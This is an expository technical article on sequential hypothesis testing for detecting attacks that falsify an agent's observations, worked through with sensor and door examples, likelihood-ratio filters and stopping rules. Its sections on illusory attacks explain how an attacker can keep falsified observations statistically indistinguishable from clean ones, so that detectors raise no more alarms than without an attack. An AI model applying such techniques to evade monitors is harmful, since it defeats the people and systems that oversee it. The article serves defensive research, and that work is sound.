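# Sequential hypothesis testing for detecting attacks on an agent's observations

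## Detecting an attack on what an agent observes

Sequential hypothesis testing is a branch of statistics for making decisions while data are still arriving. After each observation, the tester either accepts one of two explanations or waits for more data. Abraham Wald set out the theory in 1945, and engineers have long used it to detect faults in running processes. It also applies to an agent, a system that repeatedly takes in information and chooses an action, when someone may be falsifying that information. The information could be a robot's sensor readings, the screen frames given to a game-playing program, or the text that tools return to an assistant built on a language model. Each new observation adds a little evidence about whether the observations are still genuine.

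Rani and Franceschetti (2026) describe the industrial version of the problem in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. An intruder sits between a physical plant and its controller and feeds the controller signals that look like safe and stable operation, while steering the plant toward failure. They list the Stuxnet malware at Iran's uranium enrichment facility and the cyber-attack on Ukraine's power grid among the incidents that motivate such work.

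### The agent and the attacker

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. A state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone, and a reward scores each step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects. Most of the work described here uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a policy by trial and error.

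In a plain Markov decision process, the agent sees the state itself. Real agents see only an observation, which tells them less than the state would, and a partially observable Markov decision process models this. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it with seven parts: the states, the actions, the possible observations, the transition rule, the reward, the probability of each observation given the state just reached and the action that led there, and the distribution of the starting state.

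An attacker on observations controls how states are turned into observations. At step $t$, the attacker sees the environment's state $s_t$ and chooses the observation $o_t$ that the agent receives. The agent picks its action $a_t$ from $o_t$, but the environment's next state depends on $a_t$ and the true state $s_t$. If the attacker erases a pedestrian from a car's camera image, the pedestrian is still on the crossing. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, named this the state-adversarial Markov decision process, and much of the later work builds on it. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, point out that the attack leaves the dynamics and rewards unchanged, so any loss comes from the agent choosing badly.

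Attacks on an agent's actions or training data work differently from attacks on its observations. An attack on actions changes the agent's command before it reaches the environment, so the environment responds to an action the agent did not choose. An attack on training data corrupts the experience or rewards from which the agent learns, so the policy is already compromised before anyone uses it.

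The victim is the agent whose observations may be false, and its trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions it has recorded so far. The clean model is the probability distribution of the victim's observations when nobody interferes, and the attacked model is their distribution under a given attack.

Researchers usually assume that the victim has a model of the clean environment, or at least unlimited practice in it before deployment, but does not know whether an attacker is present or which attack to expect. The attacker usually knows more. In *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022), it sees the true state and the victim's full record of observations and actions, and can rehearse against the victim's policy. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the attacker knows every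 defence the victim has deployed. A real attacker may have much less knowledge and access than these worst-case assumptions allow.

A victim cannot always detect an attack by monitoring its reward. In the setting studied by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the victim has no separate reward signal at test time and can only infer how well it is doing from its observations, which the attacker controls. Even where the victim does receive rewards, they are often sparse or late, so the attack may do damage before any reward arrives.

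Rani and Franceschetti assume less knowledge on both sides. The attacker has to learn the system by eavesdropping. The victim has no model of the environment, only learned estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring, and it checks whether the rewards and successive states it observes agree with those estimates. On long enough records, the check is guaranteed to detect attacks without false alarms, with high probability, only if the smallest discrepancy that the attacker's modelling errors cause is more than twice the largest that the victim's own errors could cause. The victim therefore has to know its environment better than the attacker does, and assuming that it knows the clean model exactly is the most favourable case for the victim.

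### Two hypotheses and three costs

The victim has to decide whether its trajectory follows the clean model ($H_0$) or an attacked model ($H_1$). Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that, from the victim's position, an environment with an attacker is equivalent to a partially observable process without one, though possibly one with infinitely many states. Since false readings aren't marked as false, the victim can only test whether its readings and actions together fit one probability distribution better than another.

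A detector can raise a false alarm when there is no attack, miss an attack altogether, or detect it too late. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the attack and the alarm, during which the agent acts on false information. Requiring less evidence for an alarm catches more attacks and catches them sooner, but it also interrupts more clean runs. With a false-alarm rate of 3% per episode, an agent that runs a hundred clean episodes a day will stop unnecessarily about three times a day. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the usual measure is the mean time to false alarm, which is the expected number of steps before an alarm when there is no attack.

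How to make this trade-off depends on the application. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026), the defender watches reported travel times on a road network. Its reward decreases as the number of vehicles still on the road increases, and each false alarm reduces it further. The size of the false alarm penalty determines how cautious the trained detector is about raising an alarm.

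### How far apart two laws are

The difficulty of telling the two hypotheses apart depends on a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a clean law $P_0$ and an attacked law $P_1$ over outcomes $x$, it is

$$D(P_1\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_x P_1(x)\,\ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}.$$

The logarithm measures how strongly outcome $x$ favours "attacked" over "clean", and the sum averages it over the outcomes that occur under attack. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only if the two laws are the same.

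Take a sensor that reports "clear" 90% of the time and "obstacle" 10% of the time, each reading independent of the last. An attacker hides half of the obstacles, so the victim now sees "clear" 95% of the time. A "clear" reading contributes $\ln(0.95/0.90)\approx 0.054$ in favour of an attack, and an "obstacle" reading contributes $\ln(0.05/0.10)\approx -0.693$, which is evidence against one. The average under attack is

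$$0.95\times 0.054-0.05\times 0.693\approx 0.0167.$$

The unit is the nat, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

That small number has a practical meaning. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a false alarm and $\beta$ the probability of a miss. A standard inequality of information theory, which Franzmeyer and colleagues also use (with the two laws in the opposite order), says that any test must satisfy

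$$(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}+\beta\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\;\le\; D(P_1\,\|\,P_0).$$

For 1% false alarms and 1% misses, the left side is about 4.5 nats. The divergences of independent readings add, so a test on a fixed number of readings needs at least 270 of them to reach these error rates. If the attacker hides every obstacle, the divergence rises to $\ln(1/0.9)\approx 0.105$ per reading and the minimum falls to 43. If the divergence is zero, the inequality implies $1-\beta=\alpha$, so the alarm goes off as often with an attacker as without one, however long the victim watches.

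Swapping the two laws can change the divergence, but in either order it is zero only when the laws are identical. Franzmeyer and colleagues average under the clean law, which gives about 0.021 instead of 0.0167 in the first sensor example.

### A small change can be obvious and a large one invisible

Most research on these attacks requires the false observation to stay within some distance of the true one, called the budget, on the intuition that small changes escape notice. For a single noisy reading, whether a change is small enough to escape notice depends on the noise. If a sensor has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an attacker shifts its reading by $\epsilon$, the KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted distributions is $\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda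 and Xiang, 2026) bounds a related distance, total variation, by $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Total variation is the most by which any test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate. The paper derives the bound for noise that the defender adds on purpose, but the same calculation applies to sensor noise. For a shift of 0.05, the largest possible gap between the two rates on one reading is 4 percentage points when $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99 when $\sigma = 0.01$.

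A trajectory gives a detector much more to check than a single reading does, because each state has to follow from the one before. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested attacks of different sizes against a victim equipped with a learned anomaly detector, whose alarm rule was tuned to raise a false alarm in about 3% of episodes. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with nearly deterministic physics, a conventional learned attack with a budget of 0.05 set off the alarm in 100% of episodes. Although the attack shifted the readings only slightly, successive readings were no longer consistent with the physics.

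An attack with a budget of 1, twenty times as large, had the opposite result. It set off the alarm in 2.9% of episodes, compared with 3.1% without an attack, while the victim's average return fell from 2,595 to 6. This was a perfect illusory attack, which changes the observations but keeps their probability distribution exactly the same as in the clean model. The false observations described a plausible run, but not the one taking place. A better detector would not have helped, because the attack was designed to make the divergence zero.

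Attacks that are easier to detect also don't necessarily do more damage. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and the maximum return is 500, a crude attack with the small budget set off the alarm in 87% of episodes but left the victim with a return of 485. The perfect illusory attack cut the return to 30 and raised no more alarms than there were without an attack.

### Why a robust policy is not enough

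A policy that acted well on false observations would make detection less urgent, and much of the field has worked on building one. Randomized smoothing is a leading method. The agent adds Gaussian noise to each observation many times over and takes the action that wins most often across the noisy copies, so a small shift in the input rarely changes the winner. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, give the radius within which the action provably stays the same:

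$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the vote shares of the best and second-best actions. With shares of 90% and 10% the radius is about $1.28\,\sigma$. Covering larger attacks takes more noise, and more noise makes the agent worse at its task.

Franzmeyer and colleagues (preprint 2022, conference paper 2024) report that smoothing improved performance under attack by an average of 61% at a budget of 0.05 but only 15% at a budget of 0.2. Training against a learned attacker improved it by 10% and 8%. The 61% is hard to reconcile with the detailed scores in their appendix, where smoothing reduces the learned attack's damage from 85% to 50% of the maximum at the small budget and from 87% to 72% at the large one. The only change of 61 points is in the crude attack's damage at the small budget, which smoothing increases from 3% to 64%. Smoothing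 seems to help less as the learned attack's budget grows, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

The 2022 figures describe an older generation of smoothed agents. Sun, Gao and Weng later found that these agents earned much less reward than ordinary ones in clean conditions and were hardly more robust. A standard attack cut the smoothed agents' reward by 24% on average, while an attack that took the smoothing into account cut it by 62%, so testing with only the standard attack underestimates the danger. Their own agents, which learn with the noise present, earned on average 2.16 times as much reward as earlier smoothed agents under the strongest attack.

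The dependence on size has been harder to remove. Smoothing guarantees, including the recent ones of Li and colleagues, still cover only changes within a fixed distance. Agents that work from images can now withstand quite large changes of this kind, but Sun, Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to weak attacks, which add visible noise but barely alter what the image shows. When they produced realistic images with different content, consistent with what the agent had seen before, rewards fell by more than 50% in a range of environments, and none of the defences they tested withstood the attack.

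Robustness also lowers performance when nobody attacks. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained agents for HalfCheetah at an attack budget of 0.15. The ordinary agent scored 10,985 with no attack and −51 under the worst attack, while one of their robust agents scored 6,027 and 4,647. The robust agent is the better choice only if attacks are common.

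Venkatesh and colleagues found a larger loss from caution on a five-by-five grid. Their cautious agent keeps a list of the cells it might occupy and picks the action with the best worst-case outcome over that list. With no attacker present, its average reward was −687, against about 7 for an ordinary agent, because the list rarely shrank to a single cell and the agent often wavered until time ran out. On CartPole the same approach did not reduce reward. The attack budget on the grid was a whole cell, which is large for so small a map, so the grid result is weak evidence about robust agents in general. They suggest using the worst-case rule only while the list is long or the best two actions are nearly tied. An alarm from a sequential test could act as the switch instead, so that caution would reduce the victim's reward only in episodes where the alarm goes off.

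## The log-likelihood ratio of an observed trajectory

Detectors usually base an alarm on the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the trajectory's probability under the attacked model to its probability under the clean model. A positive value means that the trajectory is more probable under attack. For a record of fixed length and a fully specified attack, no test catches more attacks at the same false-alarm rate than one that puts a threshold on this ratio, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

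### Why the victim's policy cancels

Let $h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$ be the victim's record up to observation $o_t$. The record grows in a fixed order: the victim receives an observation, chooses an action from everything recorded so far, and receives the next observation. The probability of the whole record is therefore a product with one factor for each event. With $\pi$ for the victim's policy, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the probability of the next observation under the clean and attacked models,

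$$P_i(h_T)=p_i(o_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_{t-1}\mid h_{t-1})\;p_i(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad i=0,1.$$

The policy factor has no subscript $i$. The victim has only its record to go on, so for a given record it chooses each action with the same probability whether the readings are genuine or false. The same policy factors appear above and below the line, and they cancel:

$$\Lambda_T=\ln\frac{P_1(h_T)}{P_0(h_T)}=\ln\frac{p_1(o_0)}{p_0(o_0)}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p_1(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{p_0(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})}.$$

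Franzmeyer and colleagues write the clean and attacked distributions with the same product of policy terms, so these terms cancel in the ratio. The policy can be random and can depend on the past in any way. A separate monitoring program could therefore compute the ratio from the victim's log without knowing how the victim makes its decisions. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), which uses a sequential test to decide when a controller should abandon its initial policy, factors the trajectory's probability in the same way for a controller that remembers its entire history.

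The cancellation requires a complete log. Suppose a robot stops when its bump sensor is triggered, but the log omits the bump signal. The robot's sudden stops then carry information about the true state of the world, and their probability differs between the two models. Adding the bump signal to the log restores the cancellation.

*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) shows that the policy terms also cancel when the attack is on actions, because the victim records the action it chose. Only the probabilities of the next state remain in the ratio. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead tests whether a player in a game is following an agreed policy, so its ratio consists of action probabilities.

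### One increment per observation

Each term of the sum is an increment, which can be written $z_t$. It depends on the new observation and on what the victim already knew when the observation arrived. The victim keeps a running total and adds one increment per step:

$$\Lambda_t=\Lambda_{t-1}+z_t,\qquad z_t=\ln\frac{p_1(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{p_0(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})}.$$

Each increment is conditional on the past, so the sum also reflects readings that look ordinary on their own but are unlikely given the earlier ones.

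In many systems, each reading depends on only the previous $k$ readings, so the increment can be computed from just those $k$ and the new one. *Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation* (2019) works out this case and uses neural networks to estimate the increments from data when no formula is available.

Any further signal in the record adds a term to the increment. Russo and Proutiere show that if the victim also sees a reward at each step, and the reward depends on the action actually carried out, the added term is the log-ratio of the reward's probabilities under the two models. For continuous readings, probability densities replace probabilities.

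### Which way the sum drifts

Suppose first that an attack is under way. The next observation then follows $p_1$, and the expected increment, given the past, is

$$\mathbb{E}_1[z_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1}]=\sum_{o}p_1(o)\ln\frac{p_1(o)}{p_0(o)}=D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)\ge 0,$$

where $p_1(o)$ and $p_0(o)$ are short for the conditional probabilities. This is the KL divergence of the attacked model from the clean one for that step. If nobody is interfering, the observation follows $p_0$ instead, and

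$$\mathbb{E}_0[z_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1}]=\sum_{o}p_0(o)\ln\frac{p_1(o)}{p_0(o)}=-D(p_0\,\|\,p_1)\le 0.$$

The signs follow from the inequality $\ln x\le x-1$. It bounds the second sum above by $\sum_o p_0(o)\left(\frac{p_1(o)}{p_0(o)}-1\right)$, where $o$ ranges over the observations that can occur in a clean run. This bound equals the total of $p_1$ over those observations, minus one, so it cannot be positive. Swapping the two models gives the sign of the first sum. In both cases, the expected increment is zero only if the two models assign the same probabilities to the next observation.

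The running total therefore tends to rise under attack and fall without one, usually at different speeds because the two divergences differ. The speeds are equal when a sensor has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker adds $\epsilon$ to a reading whose clean prediction is $\mu$. The increment is then $\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2}\left(o_t-\mu-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)$, which is positive when the reading is closer to the shifted prediction than to the clean one. Its mean is $\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$ under attack and $-\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$ without one.

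The expected increments over an attacked run sum to the KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions. The long-run average of this divergence per step is the information rate $I$, which also measures how stealthy an attack is. Russo and Proutiere compute $I$ by averaging the one-step divergence over the states and actions that occur under attack. The policy therefore still affects $I$ after its factors cancel from the likelihood ratio, because it determines how often the victim encounters states and actions where the two models differ.

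### A door sensor

Take a sensor that reports at each step whether a door is open or closed. In a clean run, each reading differs from the previous one (a flip) with probability 0.1. An attacker disconnects the sensor and fabricates readings that flip with probability 0.3. The first reading is equally likely to be "open" or "closed" in both cases, so it contributes nothing. After that, there are only two possible increments:

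$$\text{flip: }\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1}\approx 1.099,\qquad \text{no flip: }\ln\frac{0.7}{0.9}\approx -0.251.$$

The average increment, or drift, is $0.3\times1.099-0.7\times0.251\approx 0.154$ under attack and $0.1\times1.099-0.9\times0.251\approx-0.116$ in a clean run.

Ten steps with three flips give a total of $3\times1.099-7\times0.251\approx1.54$. The likelihood ratio is $e^{1.54}\approx4.6$, so these readings are 4.6 times as probable under attack as in a clean run. Ten steps with one flip give a total of $-1.16$, so those readings are about 3.2 times as probable in a clean run as under attack. The total is zero when 18.6% of the steps are flips.

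A single step provides very little evidence. Under attack, seven increments in ten are negative, and the standard deviation of an increment is 0.62, four times the drift. Over $n$ increments, the accumulated drift grows in proportion to $n$, while the standard deviation of their sum grows as $\sqrt n$, so the accumulated drift takes about 16 steps to equal one standard deviation.

The order of the flips does not affect the likelihood ratio here, which is $(0.3/0.1)^K(0.7/0.9)^{n-K}$ for $K$ flips in $n$ steps. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses the same expression to monitor a deployed system, with safety failures in successive episodes in place of flips.

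Santi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs*, generalise this counting to any finite number of states. They study a controller that watches only the sequence of states while an actuator may be disobeying it. They show that, with the attacked model in the numerator of the ratio, the average increment equals the divergence of the observed transition frequencies from the clean model minus their divergence from the attacked model. The test thus compares how close each model is to what the victim has seen.

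### When the attack leaves the true state hidden

The fabricated readings were easy to score because they had nothing to do with the real door. Most attacks alter genuine readings, so the probability of a false reading depends on the true state, which the victim no longer sees. To find the probability of its record under attack, the victim has to add up every sequence of true states that could lie behind it. Let $p$ be the transition rule of the environment and $\nu$ the attacker's rule for choosing what to show. Leaving out the policy factors, the numerator of the ratio is

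$$\sum_{s_0,\dots,s_T}p(s_0)\,\nu(o_0\mid s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\nu(o_t\mid s_t,h_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

With $n$ possible states, the sum has $n^{T+1}$ terms. Even for a door with two states, a hundred steps give about $2.5\times10^{30}$ of them.

The forward filter gets the same answer without listing the sequences. It uses the fact that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action, so sequences that arrive at the same state can be merged. The filter keeps a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability under the attacked model that the true state is $s$, given the record so far. Each step takes in the old belief, the last action and the new observation, and consists of three calculations:

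$$\bar b_t(s')=\sum_s b_{t-1}(s)\,p(s'\mid s,a_{t-1})\qquad\text{(predict)}$$

$$p_1(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})=\sum_{s'}\bar b_t(s')\,\nu(o_t\mid s',h_{t-1},a_{t-1})\qquad\text{(score)}$$

$$b_t(s')=\frac{\bar b_t(s')\,\nu(o_t\mid s',h_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{p_1(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})}\qquad\text{(update)}$$

The score is the numerator of the new increment, and the next step uses the updated belief. At each step, the prediction takes about $n^2$ multiplications and the other two calculations take about $n$ each. The method stores $n$ numbers. Neither the computation per step nor the memory grows with the length of the record. With a thousand states, each step takes about a million multiplications, which a modern computer can do easily. But a state made up of ten quantities with a hundred levels each has $100^{10}$ possible values, which is far too many to compute with.

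Darwin and Kiefer (2022), in *On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models*, use a more compact form. A hidden Markov model is a process whose state changes at random and can be observed only through the readings it produces. They assign a matrix to each possible reading, multiply the starting distribution by the matrices of the readings in order, and add up the entries of the result to get the probability of the record. *Asymptotic operating characteristics of an optimal change point detection* likewise expresses the ratio as the size of one matrix product divided by the size of another. On a computer, the filter is safer than the bare product because it rescales the belief at every step and keeps only logarithms, whereas the bare product becomes too small for ordinary number formats after a few thousand readings.

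The attacker's own memory can make the calculation larger. If the attacker uses only the current true state and the victim's record, as in the attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues, the victim only needs to sum over the $n$ possible states. If the attacker also follows a private script with $m$ stages, the current stage is hidden too, and the victim must track $nm$ combinations of state and stage.

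The clean environment may also be partially observable, as when a robot has only a noisy position sensor. The victim then needs a second filter to compute the denominator, and runs it alongside the one for the numerator.

### Two steps of the filter

In another version of the door example, the attacker leaves the sensor connected but reverses each reading with probability 0.15, independently of everything else. The door still changes state with probability 0.1 per step. The sensor reports "closed", then "open", then "closed".

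| | First reading: closed | Step 1: open | Step 2: closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the door is closed, before the reading | 0.500 | 0.780 | 0.408 |
| Probability of the reading under attack | 0.500 | 0.304 | 0.436 |
| Probability of the reading when clean | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Increment | 0 | 1.112 | 1.471 |
| Belief that the door is closed, after the reading | 0.850 | 0.385 | 0.796 |

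After the first reading, the belief in "closed" is 0.85, because the attacker leaves 85% of readings alone. The door may then have moved, so the predicted probability of "closed" at step 1 is $0.85\times0.9+0.15\times0.1=0.78$. The reading "open" can come from an open door with an honest reading or a closed door with a reversed one, so its probability under attack is $0.22\times0.85+0.78\times0.15=0.304$. Its probability without an attack is 0.1, so the step adds $\ln(0.304/0.1)\approx1.112$ to the log-likelihood ratio. The belief in "closed" falls to $0.78\times0.15/0.304\approx0.385$, and step 2 repeats the calculation from this value.

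The total is 2.58, so the three readings are about 13 times as probable under attack as without one. The full sum over all eight door histories, which is feasible with only three readings, gives the same answer. The history in which the door stayed closed throughout and the attacker reversed the middle reading makes up two thirds of that sum.

The second flip adds more to the log-likelihood ratio than the first, whereas against the fabricating attacker every flip added 1.099. The two attacks produce almost the same share of flips, 30.4% and 30%. But a reversed reading usually has correct readings on either side, so the flips it causes tend to come in pairs, and the filter detects this pattern. If the third reading had been "open" again, the increment would have been $-0.467$, a stronger sign of a clean run than the $-0.251$ of the simpler example.

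The starting belief also affects the result. *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2016) allows the process to change partway through, with the new hidden state following from the old one. If the door attack begins mid-run, the last genuine reading shows where the door was. The filter should then start from certainty instead of 50%, and a flip at the first attacked step has a probability of 0.22 instead of 0.304.

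### Larger systems and uneven drift

Some systems with continuous states have an exact filter. If the environment is linear with Gaussian noise, the belief is also Gaussian, and a Kalman filter needs to track only its mean and covariance. Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, build the likelihood of an attack from the errors in this filter's predictions. An attack generally adds a systematic part to the suitably scaled errors, which are otherwise pure noise. In their model, the covariance doesn't depend on the attack or the agent's control, so the victim can compute it in advance.

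Elsewhere the victim has to approximate the sum over hidden states. To train attacks in their simulated environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced this sum with a sampled estimate that averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of taking the logarithm of their average. The average of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so a victim that scored attacks this way would systematically underestimate the evidence for them. At step 1 of the door example, the increment would be 0.787 instead of 1.112.

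Hidden states also make the increments harder to describe. Darwin and Kiefer point out that the increments may be dependent and unbounded, and that their expected value can change from step to step. They prove that the average increment converges with probability one, but the limit can differ between trajectories. In one of their examples, two models disagree about all later readings if the first reading is "a", and the log-likelihood ratio falls by about 0.059 per step. If the first reading is "b", which happens half the time, the models agree from then on and the likelihood ratio stays at 3/2. An attack that affects only one part of a building would behave similarly, since a robot that never goes there collects no evidence of the attack.

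*Rényi Divergence in General Hidden Markov Models* (2021) gives conditions under which two hidden Markov models have a single well-defined divergence rate. The rate depends on how unpredictable the attacked readings are given their whole past. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) cites David Blackwell's result that this quantity has no closed formula in general, so the divergence rate has to be estimated by simulation or bounded. For the door sensor with reversed readings, a calculation that uses only the two preceding readings gives a drift of 0.176 under attack, and using the full record can only increase it. Scoring the same readings with the fixed values 1.099 and $-0.251$ gives 0.159, so the filter's drift is at least 10% higher.

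### Readings that a clean environment cannot produce

Now suppose that the door is locked and a genuine reading can never flip. A flipped reading then has probability zero under the clean model, so its increment is infinite and no later reading can bring the total back down. If the clean model is correct, one such reading proves that something has interfered.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* uses a test that rejects the clean model at the first transition that has probability zero under that model. The rule adds no false alarms, because a clean run has zero probability of containing such transitions. When the divergence rate is infinite, the rule also keeps the expected time to rejection below a fixed number, however low the permitted false-alarm probability. In an example of Darwin and Kiefer's, one model can produce readings that the other cannot. In runs where those readings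 occur, the test takes at most three readings on average, whatever error rates the tester requires.

In a deterministic environment, the last state and action determine the next state, so nearly every careless alteration is impossible under the clean model. The perfect illusory attack on the HalfCheetah runner escaped detection only because the runner's starting position was random, so the attacker could start from a different but equally plausible one. If the starting position had also been fixed, the first altered reading would have revealed the attack.

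Many theoretical results exclude such giveaways by assumption. Russo and Proutiere consider only attacks that never cause a transition the clean model rules out. This condition, called absolute continuity, holds easily when random noise affects every part of the state. They also require any rewards the victim sees to be random, because with deterministic rewards the ratio may not be defined and attacks can be easy to detect. A finite information rate therefore applies only to attacks that avoid these giveaways.

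A reading can also be impossible under the attacked model. If an attacker always reports "closed", a single "open" sends the total to minus infinity. That rules out this attack up to that moment, but not a different attack or one that starts later. If a reading is impossible under both models, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The victim should then raise the alarm because the clean model is wrong, though the cause may be an attack it had not considered or a fault in its own model.

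The main practical danger of an infinite increment is that a fault such as a loose wire or a rounding error can produce a reading to which the model gives probability zero, and the victim would then treat the whole run as attacked. A common precaution is to give every possible reading at least a small probability. If the victim assumes that a locked door's reading flips once in a thousand steps, a flip adds $\ln(0.3/0.001)\approx5.7$ nats to the log-likelihood ratio against the fabricating attacker. About 16 steps without another flip bring the total back to where it was, but a second flip soon after the first takes it above 11 nats.

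## Filtrations, stopping times and tests checked at every step

A victim that updates its likelihood ratio after every reading can also decide each time whether to raise the alarm. Checking this often changes the test's error rates, and which guarantees still hold depends on what information the decision uses.

### What the victim knows at each step

Suppose the door sensor reports "closed", "closed", "open". After the second reading, the victim can tell that the reading has not flipped yet. After the third, it can tell that the reading has flipped. It cannot tell at either point whether the fourth reading will be a flip. Each new reading lets the victim answer more questions, and it can still answer all the earlier ones.

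A filtration represents the victim's growing knowledge as a sequence $\mathcal F_0\subseteq\mathcal F_1\subseteq\mathcal F_2\subseteq\cdots$, where $\mathcal F_t$ contains every event that the record up to step $t$ either confirms or rules out. The likelihood ratio at step $t$ depends only on that record, so the victim always knows its current value.

An entry in the record can contain much more than a door reading. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) sets up a filtration for a deployed language model. Each entry consists of the prompt or context, the model's response, and any feedback from a user, a tool or the environment. The next prompt may depend on all earlier entries.

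### Rules for when to stop

A stopping time $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop that never needs information from the future. At every step $t$, the record up to $t$ must settle whether the rule has already told the victim to stop:

$$\{\tau\le t\}\in\mathcal F_t\quad\text{for every }t.$$

The first step at which the likelihood ratio exceeds 100 is a stopping time $\tau$. In the test for the attacker who fabricates door readings, each flip multiplies the ratio by 3 and each reading without a flip multiplies it by 7/9. If the first five readings are all flipped, the ratio reaches 243 and the victim stops at step 5. In some runs the ratio never exceeds 100, and then $\tau=\infty$.

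"Stop at the last step before the attack" is not a stopping time, because every reading up to that step is genuine and the victim has the same record as in a run where the attack begins an hour later or never. "Stop when the ratio is at its highest value of the day" is not a stopping time either, because at noon the victim doesn't know whether the ratio will go higher in the afternoon.

If an alarm depends only on the record, the step at which it first goes off is a stopping time. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) calls such an alarm $\alpha$-valid if, whenever the clean model is correct, the probability that it ever goes off is at most $\alpha$, even in a run that never ends. An ordinary significance test guarantees its error rate only at one sample size chosen in advance.

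### Why a 5% test gives more than 5% false alarms

Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials, where investigators analyse the results every few months and may stop early. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the error rates for the classical case, in which investigators repeat a two-sided 5% test at equal intervals on all the data so far. The two treatments they compare are equally good, and the outcomes follow a normal distribution with known variance.

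| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | |
| 1,000 | 53% | |

Each look is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. Five tests on separate data would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time, and ten would produce one 40% of the time. The figures in the table are lower because successive looks share most of their data, but they keep rising with more looks, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain. Klim McPherson had already published nearly the same result for ten looks in 1974, with a corrected level of 1.07%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

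The corrected levels work only if the investigators fix the number of looks in advance. An agent that checks its observations at every step for as long as it runs has no fixed number of looks.

People who monitor AI systems still make this mistake. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies pipelines in which one language model grades another's output and either may change over time. The paper describes a rolling z-test as the industry default. Among streams with no change, this test raised false alarms on 75% in one dataset and 67% in another, while a test designed for continuous checking raised them on 3%.

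A likelihood-ratio test checked at every step still raises too many false alarms if its threshold comes from a fixed-sample test. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) work out the best 5% test of a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time, using 280 tosses. The test rejects fairness when the likelihood ratio exceeds 0.962, which corresponds to at least 154 heads. A head on the first toss raises the ratio to 1.2, so a victim that applied this threshold after every toss would raise a false alarm on the first toss in half of all clean runs.

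### The likelihood ratio is a martingale in clean runs

Let $L_t=e^{\Lambda_t}$ be the likelihood ratio after reading $t$, with $L_0=1$ before any reading arrives. In clean runs $L_t$ is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. This property gives a threshold that works at all steps together.

Start with the victim's record $h_{t-1}$ and its latest action $a_{t-1}$. The ratio $L_{t-1}$ is then a known number, and only the next observation is random. In a clean run that observation follows $p_0$, so

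$$\mathbb E_0[L_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1}]=L_{t-1}\sum_o p_0(o)\,\frac{p_1(o)}{p_0(o)}=L_{t-1}\sum_o p_1(o)=L_{t-1}.$$

The clean probabilities cancel, and the attacked probabilities add up to one.

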